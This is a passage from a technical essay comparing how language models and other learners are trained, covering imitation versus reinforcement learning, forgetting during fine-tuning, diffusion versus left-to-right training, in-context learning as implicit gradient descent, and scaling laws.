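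Temporal-difference learning also differs from the other two cases because its targets are the learner's own estimates, which can make an update formula diverge even though it converges with supplied labels. Suppose a program values two successive positions at w and 2w, there is no reward, and the true value of both is zero. If it updates only the first position, each step changes w to w + α(2w − w) = (1 + α)w, so w grows without limit. With the true value as a fixed label, the same formula would give (1 − α)w, which shrinks to zero. Practical systems avoid this divergence mostly by training on the positions they actually reach.

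### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejects supervised learning as a model of natural learning. In a September 2025 podcast interview quoted by Rothschild, Sutton said, "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature," and pointed out that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Rothschild agrees that animals are not given labels in nature, but he replies that they may construct their own corrections from experience, for example by predicting what they will sense next, and that some reward signals in the brain resemble temporal-difference errors.

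Part of this dispute is about words. Rothschild calls learning supervised whenever a graded correction drives it. In a course reading list, Rothschild notes that Sutton and Barto's textbook presents reinforcement learning as a third paradigm, beside supervised and unsupervised learning, because the learner acts without labelled examples.

Researchers also disagree about where abilities come from. The same reading list describes *Reward is Enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, as arguing that maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment could produce perception, language, memory and planning. On that view, a learner would acquire language by seeking reward, whereas a language model uses language as its training data.

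### Imitation and reinforcement in formulas

Developers use both imitation and reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models, which makes a direct comparison possible. The model gives each possible answer y to a question x a probability π(y|x). Imitation, which developers call supervised fine-tuning, raises the log-probability of an answer taken from a dataset. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning takes an answer from the model itself and weights its log-probability by how good the answer was. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two losses as

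L_imitation = −E[log π(y|x)], with y from the data

L_RL = −E[A(x, y) log π(y|x)], with y from the model

E stands for an average. The advantage A(x, y) compares the reward for y with the rewards for other answers to the same question, so it is negative when y is worse than average.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The model applies softmax to one adjustable score per answer, which gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.4. The table shows how one gradient step changes each score, before multiplying by the learning rate.

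| Method | Answer used | Weight | Change to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | B, from the data | 1 | −0.30, +0.90, −0.60 |
| Reinforcement | A, chosen 30% of the time | 0.6 | +0.42, −0.06, −0.36 |
| Reinforcement | B, chosen 10% of the time | 0.6 | −0.18, +0.54, −0.36 |
| Reinforcement | C, chosen 60% of the time | −0.4 | +0.12, +0.04, −0.16 |

When the model chooses B, the reinforcement step is 0.6 times the imitation step. But on average, reinforcement learning changes the scores by +0.18, +0.06 and −0.24. It mostly raises the score of the correct answer that the model already preferred, while imitation lowers it because the dataset contains a different answer.

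The formulas extend Rothschild's argument to policy gradients, since each step is a weighted imitation step on the model's own answer. The recasting stops being useful when the model rarely produces a correct answer. If a model answers a question correctly once in a thousand attempts and training samples eight answers, there is a 99.2 per cent chance that all eight are wrong. In that case every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. An imitation learner, by contrast, can learn from a correct answer that it would almost never have produced.

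### Learners that produce their own data

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, is a clear example of a learner that makes its own data. Its network takes a position and returns a probability pₐ for each move a and a predicted result v. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore possible continuations, and this produces better move probabilities, qₐ. The game eventually ends with a result z. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training reduces

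(z − v)² − Σ qₐ log pₐ

The first term of AlphaZero's loss trains the network to predict the game's result. The second has the same form as a language model's loss, so AlphaZero also learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search rather than the people who wrote a body of text.

The source of the targets affects how good the learner can become. Suppose experts choose a losing move in a position 60 per cent of the time. A model trained to predict their moves reaches its lowest loss on that position by giving the losing move a probability of 0.6. AlphaZero lowers the move's probability once its search finds the refutation. A better network then makes the search stronger, which gives the network better targets. Self-play also takes the program to positions its own mistakes lead to, so it can learn to correct them. However, AlphaZero needs a clear winner and rules that a computer can run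 millions of times, and few activities outside games and formal mathematics offer both so easily.

Self-generated data also complicates the division of a learner into data, architecture and optimiser. Under the map definition, the input to the algorithm is the dataset for a pretrained language model, but for AlphaZero it is the rules of the game, and the games it plays are intermediate results. A researcher can train two language models on identical text with different optimisers. But changing AlphaZero's optimiser changes how it plays and therefore which games it trains on, so the researcher can keep its data fixed only by stopping it from generating any.

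### Generalising to changed rules

Current chatbots combine both methods. They are pretrained on text and then fine-tuned, often with reinforcement learning. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four cards. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used "left" and "right". Each task had a text version and one with images.

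Chu and colleagues started both methods from the same checkpoint of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which had already undergone some supervised fine-tuning, and gave them equal computation. They also ran tests that kept the rules but changed the images, from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities.

| What changed in the test | Start (%) | After reinforcement (%) | After imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
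| Card values, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Directions, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Directions, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| City | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

Imitation made the model worse in every test. In text navigation, it almost completely lost an ability that it had at the start.

The gains from reinforcement learning depended on conditions largely unrelated to its loss. A checking program gave the model feedback, and the model could revise its answer. In the text card game, training with up to ten attempts improved the score under the changed rule by 5.99 percentage points, compared with 0.48 for training with a single attempt. Reinforcement learning also failed when Chu and colleagues skipped the initial supervised fine-tuning, because the base model gave rambling answers that the checker could not reward.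 It also could not restore the performance of a model that had already had too much supervised fine-tuning.

Later work attributes much of the gap to the data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long written-out reasoning, and that another well-known comparison used only brief training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary imitation can match or beat reinforcement learning when the data are suitable.

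Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, examined how much data reinforcement learning and imitation should each get in a fair comparison. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, then tested it on twelve other kinds of task, including science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitation did less well when it had one correct answer per problem, but reinforcement learning had sampled eight answers per problem.

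Hou and colleagues then enlarged the imitation dataset. With about 39,000 correct answers, as many as had appeared during reinforcement learning, imitation scored only slightly lower than reinforcement learning. When they also added about 98,000 answers with wrong final results, to match the total number of answers in reinforcement learning, the scores matched. Wrong answers may help because many contain correct intermediate steps. Another model identified 138 solution methods in the answers, and larger datasets covered more of the rare ones.

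Imitation training on the best dataset generalised better than reinforcement learning, but 90 per cent of that dataset came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. The result is therefore strong evidence that a learner with a different loss can get the benefit of reinforcement learning from a good set of answers. It does not show that developers could have done without reinforcement learning, because they still needed a way to find those answers.

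### Forgetting earlier abilities

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared imitation with reinforcement learning at equal scores on the new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning left earlier abilities nearly unchanged, while imitation improved performance on the new task but substantially weakened those abilities.

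They explain the difference by how far the model's answers move from where they began. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)]

which is zero when the distributions q and p are the same. In the three-answer example, a model that keeps only its correct answers gives A a probability of 0.75 and B 0.25. Its divergence from the starting model is ln 2.5, or 0.92, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. A model that always answers B, as in the imitation data, has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30.

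Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient learning converges to the perfect solution closest to the starting model. The proof treats training as repeatedly filtering out wrong answers and refitting the model to the rest. Ordinary gradient steps need not converge to that solution. With one score per answer, as in the example, they increasingly favour A, which has a probability of about 0.95 by the time the model is 99 per cent accurate. The resulting model is still much closer to the starting model than one that always answers B.

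A small experiment tested the explanation directly. A network had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by naming any digit of the right kind, so many different answers were correct. Forgetting was measured as the loss of the ability to recognise pictures of clothes. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the network, compared with 71 per cent in the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that required the smallest change and trained the network to imitate them, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

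They also tested whether reinforcement learning retains earlier abilities because it pushes down wrong answers. A version that imitated only the model's own correct answers, with no negative weights, retained those abilities about as well as the full method. A method that learned from both good and bad answers from outside the model forgot about as much as ordinary imitation. The protection therefore came from training on the model's own answers, called on-policy training. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found on-policy methods less prone to forgetting.

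*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple linear model in which several answers have the same meaning but different styles. Even when the demonstrations are correct, learning their style shifts the boundary between meanings and disrupts what the model had learned before. Exact policy gradients avoid this if the model starts with no preference among the styles, because equally good answers then keep equal probabilities.

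If the benefit comes from on-policy data, a learner should be able to get it without an explicit reward. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the question and a demonstration, but the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's. On a tool-use test, the model solved 42 per cent of the tasks without a demonstration and all of them with one.

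Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues then taught a model facts about natural disasters that had happened after its pretraining. Self-distillation reached 89 per cent accuracy on direct questions and 98 per cent on questions that used the facts indirectly. Imitation reached 80 per cent on both. Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computation. It also depended on the model's ability to learn from a demonstration in its input, so a version with 3 billion parameters did worse with self-distillation than with imitation, while a version with 14 billion did seven points better.

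Not all the evidence supports a simple law of forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that a larger KL divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, although each correlation rested on only six measurements. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier experiments used tasks that were too old or too similar. They trained an image-and-text model on five recent tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. GRPO and GSPO are two common forms of policy-gradient learning.

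| Method | Mean accuracy just after learning each task (%) | Mean accuracy after all five tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7 | 67.3 |

Reinforcement learning still forgot less than imitation, but it lost 10 to 15 points. Luo and colleagues prove that the drop on an old task is limited by how much the model's behaviour changes on that task's questions. If the old and new tasks are very different, a small change in behaviour on the new task gives only a weak guarantee against forgetting. Their method adds a term to the loss that discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. This term reduced forgetting about as much as switching from imitation to reinforcement learning did.

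### Left to right or in any order

Language models can also learn from the same text with different prediction tasks. The usual left-to-right (autoregressive) model predicts each word from those before it. A masked diffusion model hides a random share of the words and predicts them from the rest, including words that come later. It makes a new random selection each time it trains on a passage. A ten-word sentence gives a left-to-right model ten prediction problems and a diffusion model 5,120, counting each hidden word in every possible combination of hidden words.

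Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 left-to-right models with the same optimiser settings and the same transformer design, except that the diffusion models could also attend to later words. On 100 million tokens of web text, the left-to-right model had a much lower loss after one pass (7.07 against 10.65). Its best loss was 3.71, after 50 passes, and further training made it worse. The diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving. The difference of 0.16 means that the diffusion model gave the correct tokens about 17 per cent more probability, on a geometric average.

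Repeated text was almost as useful as new text for about 4 passes in left-to-right training and about 100 in diffusion training. The computation diffusion needed to overtake left-to-right training grew as the amount of distinct text to the power of 2.17, so doubling the text required about 4.5 times the computation. Which model is better therefore depends on whether data or computation is scarcer.

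Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute diffusion's advantage to the variety of prediction orders. When they trained left-to-right models on 16 different orderings of each text, the loss came close to that of diffusion. Hiding some input words or randomly switching off attention connections did not help. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that diffusion performs better when text is limited. This held in a matched comparison of coding models, where the diffusion model had 1.7 billion parameters. Adding noise to left-to-right training narrowed the gap but did not close it.

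Two replies dispute this explanation. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) concludes that the benefit comes mainly from randomly dropping tokens, and that left-to-right models do as well or better with suitable random dropout and weight decay. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced the original gap and then increased the optimiser's weight decay. In models with 257 million parameters, trained on 100 million distinct tokens, the ranking changed:

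| Training task | Loss with usual weight decay | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The last two losses are too close to show which method did better, because the diffusion figure is only an upper bound on that model's true loss. Xu and colleagues also tuned the weight decay for left-to-right training and reused it for diffusion. But diffusion's large advantage in the original comparison depended on an optimiser setting that worked badly for left-to-right training when the text was repeated many times.

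Masking still helped a little after this correction. When Xu and colleagues kept left-to-right prediction but added a second objective on partly masked text, the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that adding this objective helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much distinct text, though each step takes more computation.

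## Learning inside a trained network without changing its weights

The training methods described so far all change a network's weights, but a trained language model can also learn a new task from its input while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, if a user labels a few positive film reviews "dax" and a few negative ones "wug", then adds an unlabeled review, a good model will usually label it correctly, although this rule was not in its training data.

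Under the map definition, in-context learning is a learning algorithm because it takes examples and returns answers for new inputs. But nobody wrote its update rule, and whatever rule the model follows came from training, which combined an optimiser, an architecture and a body of text. Such a model involves an outer learner, which sets the weights, and an inner learner, which works with fixed weights, and the two may follow quite different rules.

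### A gradient step inside an attention layer

A single layer of linear attention can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in its input, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). Suppose the input contains two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and asks for the answer at x = 3. An ordinary learner could fit y = wx, starting from w = 0, with half the mean squared error as its loss. One gradient step gives

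w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ

where N is the number of examples. With a learning rate of 0.2, w is 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, so the learner predicts 3.

The attention layer gets the same answer without calculating w. It uses each xᵢ as a key, each yᵢ as a value and the new input as the query, and scales the result by η/N:

(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_new) = 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3

Both calculations add up the same products in a different order. The layer also subtracts the new prediction for each example from its label, leaving remainders of 1 and 2. A second layer repeats the calculation on these remainders and adds 1.5, bringing the prediction to 4.5. A third layer brings it to 5.25, closer to the correct answer, 6. The layers' weights never change, because the altered labels store the progress of learning.

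Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training finds this solution. They generated random linear problems, each with ten examples, and used Adam to train one linear attention layer to predict the answer for a new input. The trained layer had the same error as one gradient step with the best learning rate. After a simple rescaling, its weights also matched those they had constructed by hand. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that, for a standard kind of random regression problem, the one-layer model with the lowest loss performs exactly one gradient step. In the experiment, an outer learner using Adam produced an inner learner that used plain gradient descent, with a learning rate set by training.

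The inner rule depends on the architecture. The trained networks with several layers learned to correct for the curvature of the loss and did better than plain gradient descent. A single layer of ordinary attention, which uses similarity scores to weight an average, couldn't match even one gradient step, although two such calculations in parallel can roughly cancel the error. In most language models, each token can draw only on earlier tokens. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes constructions for this case that process the examples one after another with steps that never shrink, a method that is not guaranteed to reach the best solution.

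Even in the simplest case, the layer's formula describes both gradient descent and kernel smoothing, a statistical method in which each example contributes its label in proportion to its similarity to the new input. Von Oswald and colleagues accept the kernel smoothing description for a single layer, but argue that it doesn't capture how deeper networks repeatedly correct their predictions.

### What pretrained language models do

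These networks learned only regression, whereas a language model learns to predict text. The construction proves that some set of weights would make a transformer perform gradient descent on its input. It does not prove that ordinary pretraining produces such weights, a distinction Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) draw in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*

Shen and colleagues looked for evidence of the second claim in LLaMA-7B, an older open language model. In a network of that size, the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99 per cent zeros, but LLaMA-7B's are much less sparse. This is weak evidence against the claim, because a network that represented the same numbers along different axes would have dense matrices and still compute the same function.

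Shen and colleagues have a stronger argument based on the order of examples. Full-batch gradient descent gives the same result in any order, but a language model's answers change when the examples in its input are rearranged. They confirmed the difference by giving the model eight labelled news articles in ten different orders. This rules out full-batch gradient descent as an explanation of in-context learning, but not every method that takes examples one at a time. They also found that in-context learning and gradient descent changed the model's output probabilities differently, and concluded that the equivalence of the two was still an open hypothesis.

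Later work has not identified the inner rule. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 could perform regression from examples in their input. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that in-context learning behaved like both gradient descent and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples. It also cites evidence that transformers use higher-order methods, which account for the loss's curvature. When several rules produce similar answers, comparing their answers with a model's cannot show which rule the model uses.

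Another line of work avoids this problem by proving an exact identity. Between its attention layers, a transformer has feedforward layers, small networks that process each token separately. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that adding context to the input has the same effect on a transformer block as removing the context and changing the feedforward weights. Let a be what the attention layer passes on without the context, and a + d what it passes on with it. If W is the first feedforward matrix, then

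W(a + d) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ/‖a‖²

For example, let W = (3, 2), a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1). With the context, the output is 3 + 2 = 5. Without it, the output is 3, but changing W to (5, 2) brings it back to 5.

The identity is correct, but it doesn't show that the model learns by gradient descent. Any change in a matrix's input can be rewritten as a change in the matrix, just as the earlier rescaling could be described as a change to the data, the network or the optimiser. The equivalent update also depends on *a*, so a different question needs a different ΔW, and the update does not persist once the context is gone. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity to other positions in the text but leaves studying language-trained models to future work.

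The inner learner may also resemble a reinforcement learner when its input contains attempts paired with rewards. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) proves that attention can combine these attempts much as a policy-gradient method does, by giving more weight to those with higher rewards. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

### Data that produce an inner learner

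Whether an inner learner appears depends on the training data. In 2022, Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters with labels, then tested them on new characters whose labels appeared only in the input. In-context learning emerged when characters came in bursts, meaning that a character was likely to reappear soon after it had appeared, and when there were many rare characters. It was stronger when the same character could have different labels in different sequences.

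These conditions change which strategy lowers the loss. If a few characters keep the same labels throughout training, the network can store the answers in its weights. Storing them is much less useful when each character is rare or its label changes, but looking back at a recent example still works. Ordinary text is similar in that an unusual name may appear ten times in one article and then hardly ever again. Chan and colleagues also found that a skewed distribution, with a few very common characters and many rare ones, allowed a network to learn in both ways.

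Recurrent networks trained on the same data did not develop in-context learning in these experiments, so both the data and the architecture mattered. Training length can matter too. In 2023, Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning in small transformers often appeared and later faded as the networks switched to using answers stored in their weights, even though the training loss kept falling. Two networks with the same update rule, architecture and data can therefore differ in whether they contain an inner learner if one trains for longer.

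### Optimisers and attention as memories

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) argue that outer and inner learners differ only in level. They hold that optimisers and architectures are fundamentally the same kind of thing, and that both are associative memories, by which they mean that each maps keys to values and improves the mapping by reducing some objective.

Linear attention fits this description directly. Call its state M, and suppose the objective for a token with key k and value v is −⟨Mk, v⟩, which is low when the memory turns the key into something that points in the direction of the value. Its gradient with respect to M is −vkᵀ, so one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 gives

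M ← M + vkᵀ

This is the linear attention update from the section on architecture, apart from which way round the table is written.

Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, gets the same treatment. The optimiser keeps a running total m of past gradients and moves the weights by that total instead of by the latest gradient g:

m ← m + ηg

W ← W − m

The first line is a gradient step on the objective −⟨m, g⟩. Momentum therefore accumulates gradients the way linear attention accumulates tokens. Gradient descent on the main weights can also be described as a memory that links each layer's inputs to the errors they led to.

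| Memory | What it receives | What it adds at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Layer weights W | Input x and error signal u | −ηuxᵀ |
| Momentum m | Gradient g | ηg |
| Linear attention M | Key k and value v | vkᵀ |

Behrouz and colleagues order these memories by how often they change. When someone uses a transformer, its attention memory changes with every token, while its feedforward weights never change. On this view, pretraining is also a form of in-context learning, with the entire training set as its context.

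The mathematics is correct, but the recasting is very easy. Any running total, a ← a + b, is a gradient step on −⟨a, b⟩, including a shop's record of its total sales. The argument about how the levels interact is more informative. The architecture produces the gradients that the optimiser has to store, so the best optimiser may depend on the architecture. Behrouz and colleagues therefore treat the architecture and the training process as one unit, which they call a neural learning module. This agrees with the evidence that changing either part can change the finished predictor.

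Hope is a language model built to test the idea of memories that change at different speeds. One part of it generates its own keys, values and learning rates as it processes text. Another part is a chain of feedforward blocks, some of which update often and adapt quickly, while others update rarely and retain information for longer. Unlike an ordinary transformer, Hope changes some of its weights while it is in use.

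Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope and several competing models from scratch on the same data mixture, using AdamW with a learning rate tuned for each model.

| Test | Transformer | Hope |
|---|---|---|
| Average on language and common-sense tests, 760 million parameters | 50.1 | 52.3 |
| Same average, 1.3 billion parameters | 53.4 | 58.0 |
| Extracting facts from documents (SWDE) | 71.4 | 65.9 |
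| Extracting facts from documents (FDA) | 67.3 | 41.9 |
| Finding the right item among several in 16,000 tokens | 61.4 | 14.8 |
| Parity, two sets of test strings | 46.4 and 0 | 100 and 100 |

Hope did better on the general tests and at keeping track of a changing state, but the transformer was much better at looking up exact details. The comparison of architectures showed the same trade-off between attention and recurrent memory. Titans, an earlier model with a memory that also updates as it reads, averaged 56.8 at the larger size, so it already had most of the gain over the transformer. A version of Hope with ordinary attention scored 60.8 on the lookup test, about the same as the transformer.

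The multi-speed memory helped more when a model had to learn two things in turn. Behrouz and colleagues converted the feedforward blocks of a Llama 3 model so that they could update during use, then gave the model material on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that very few people speak, one after the other. Ordinary in-context learning worked for each language separately, but the model's translations became much worse when it had to learn both in sequence. With three extra levels of memory, the converted model learned both in sequence and nearly matched the results of ordinary in-context learning on one language at a time.

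These experiments support using memories that update at different speeds. They are less relevant to the claim that optimisers and architectures are the same kind of thing, because someone could have designed Hope without believing that claim.

### Can a fixed network keep learning?

Learning two languages in turn is a small case of continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines this as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models lack this ability. If a user explains something in one conversation, the model won't remember it in the next unless other software saves it.

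Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares training by gradient descent to human evolution, and in-context learning to what a person learns in a lifetime. This analogy makes the inner learner more important. Evolution slowly compressed the experience of many ancestors into DNA, much as pretraining compresses a vast amount of text into weights. A person can then learn a skill from a few examples, and so can a trained model. Evolution and gradient descent are also linked mathematically, because under certain assumptions the expected change in an inherited trait follows the gradient of fitness.

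Buckman does not claim that the analogy is perfect. Language models already have more parameters than human DNA could store, and they start a conversation far more capable than a newborn baby. The analogy also leaves open how much the inner learner can achieve. A person can become an expert over twenty years, and a network with fixed weights would have to do something comparable using only its input.

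Sceptics argue that a network cannot acquire the ability to learn without weight changes by imitation. Suppose a transformer is trained to predict the moves of DQN, a program that learns to play Atari games, as DQN goes from random play to expertise over a million steps. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights. The transformer may copy DQN's play at any stage it has seen, but the sceptics expect it to stop improving where the records of DQN's training end, whereas DQN could go on to discover new strategies.

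DQN improves through a long series of weight changes, each depending on the ones before. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from its input. An ideal learner that could search all possible programs would find DQN's learning algorithm and run it, but a transformer can only find functions that its own layers can compute. According to the sceptics, the only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out, and a system that does so is running the original algorithm instead of imitating it.

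The construction by von Oswald and colleagues proves that a network with fixed weights can carry out some learning steps, but each step requires a layer. In the two-example problem, the error halves at every layer, so 20 layers would reduce it to about a millionth of its starting value. But learning a video game from scratch takes far more steps than any transformer has layers.

However, an inner learner doesn't need to take the same steps to reach the same result. A formula can find the best straight line at once, and trained transformers can improve on plain gradient descent. The argument therefore depends on whether long courses of learning have shortcuts that a network can find. Algorithm distillation, in which a transformer (the student) learns from records of another program's training (the teacher), could test this. A convincing experiment would cut the records off while the teacher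 was still improving, then check whether the student surpassed the best performance in them. The sceptics say that published experiments have not shown this, since a student that quickly reaches the teacher's best score may have learned only the task and not how to learn.

### The linear algebra thought experiment

A thought experiment extends the sceptical argument from games to ideas. Suppose a language model is trained on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, and then receives several linear algebra textbooks in its input. Could it answer hard questions that the books don't answer, and develop the subject further?

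Sceptics predict that a model could not learn linear algebra from a textbook without changing its weights. The concepts depend on one another, so a sentence about eigenvectors means little to a reader who does not yet understand matrices. A human student spends weeks on the early chapters, and the resulting changes in the brain make the later ones readable. The model would process every new token with the same weights and a fixed number of layers, so it would have to work out matrices, then matrix multiplication, then eigenvectors in one pass through the network.

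One reply is that the model can write notes. Each written token becomes part of the input, so a conclusion from the last layer can return to the first layer as text. If a model has 100 layers and writes 10,000 tokens, up to a million layers of computation can depend on one another in sequence. The number of layers in a single pass therefore doesn't limit the whole calculation. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to write notes that will be useful to it later.

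The sceptics answer that a model's notes are just more textbook material. Good textbooks already contain clear explanations, and if the model cannot understand those in a single pass, it won't understand its own notes either. A person's notes help because the person has changed while writing them. If someone could send their notes on a new subject back to their younger self, the younger self would save some time but would still need weeks of study.

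Another reply is that the keys and values a transformer stores for earlier tokens affect its output on the next token much as changed weights would. After the model reads a good explanation of matrices, for example, the keys and values stored for the last few words might represent the concept in a form that later tokens can use directly. On this view, there is no sharp difference between updating weights and adding to the stored keys and values.

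One objection to this reply is that the architecture lets a layer use only what was computed for earlier tokens at the same depth. The most developed ideas form in the upper layers, and they can reach the lower layers of later tokens only through written tokens, each of which carries at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000. Defenders accept this limit but expect that a model could learn to choose words that its early layers quickly turn into a useful representation. They also argue that many valuable tasks, including much of AI research, build mostly on concepts already in the weights.

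The dispute depends on how much a well-chosen piece of text can convey in a single pass, so counting layers cannot settle it. A different architecture would also change the answer. If the first layer could read the last layer's output for the previous token, ideas could accumulate without passing through words. Hope's changing blocks also remove this restriction. In both cases, the outer learner's update rule could stay the same.

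### Experiments with notes and weight changes

Harrington and colleagues compared learning through written notes with learning through weight changes in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026). They tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Two left the weights fixed. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the instructions at the start of the model's input and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE edits a written playbook as it gains experience. The other methods included ordinary imitation, self-distillation, the reinforcement learning method GRPO, and ways of compressing context.

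In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then to answer biology questions, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA raised the financial score by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of this gain disappeared after the biology stage. ACE showed the same pattern, but more mildly. Only self-distillation, which changes the weights, finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

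This supports the view that written notes are a poor substitute for weight changes, but for a different reason than the one in the thought experiment. GEPA lost its financial skill because it rewrote the instructions to suit biology, which removed the text that had helped with finance. A system that stored separate instructions for each subject could avoid this loss if it could select the right ones.

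The ranking changed when the model had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia while keeping those that had not. Harrington and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1 by how well their words matched the correct ones. GEPA did best on changed facts, reaching 0.24 in the last of three rounds, though its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Each new round trained the model to stay close to its previous answers, which helps when skills accumulate but not when some old answers have become wrong. GRPO adapted to the changed facts without such a loss.

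Both approaches helped in a test that required a chain of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. On three-step chains, a written playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's successful attempts raised its rate from zero to 40 per cent. Success rates fell sharply on longer chains, and the trained model completed only 6.7 per cent of ten-step chains.

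These results show that a model can learn usefully from experience while its weights stay fixed, and that changing the weights doesn't guarantee such learning. They test the sceptical argument only indirectly. The model was small, and in most of the tests it answered without first writing out its reasoning, so those tests excluded the mechanism that the defenders rely on most. None of the tasks required the model to master a body of new, interdependent concepts.

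Sceptics supported the argument with reports that language models fall back on familiar ideas when a problem is new enough, and that they fail when their input contains many layers of unfamiliar material. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. A long proof establishes intermediate results that appear nowhere in the training data and then uses them to establish others, so both claims now look too strong as general statements.

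The proofs do not refute the argument, because a model that proves a new theorem can draw on centuries of mathematics already stored in its weights. In the linear algebra experiment, which nobody has run, the model would start with no knowledge of the subject and would have to get all of it from its input.

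## What optimiser, architecture and data each add as training grows

Many of the comparisons in earlier sections tested learners at a single size and budget. Forecasting requires more, because learners that score equally well today may score very differently after a thousandfold increase in computation, as the line and the curve did once they had more data points to fit. For language models, researchers usually study growth with a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to the resources used to train it.

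### Shifting a curve and tilting it

The simplest scaling law uses only the training computation C, which researchers count in single arithmetic operations:

L = E + A/C^α

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited training because nobody can predict the next word perfectly. The rest, A/C^α, is the reducible loss. If the exponent α is 0.1, using ten times the computation reduces it to 79 per cent of its previous value. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the reducible loss is a straight line. Changing the coefficient A shifts the line up or down, and changing α changes its slope.

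The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it reduces the computation needed for a given result. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat this gain as a function f(C). If the old learner uses computation C, the new one reaches the same loss with C/f(C). For two straight lines on the logarithmic graph,

f(C) = (A_old/A_new)^(1/α_new) × C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

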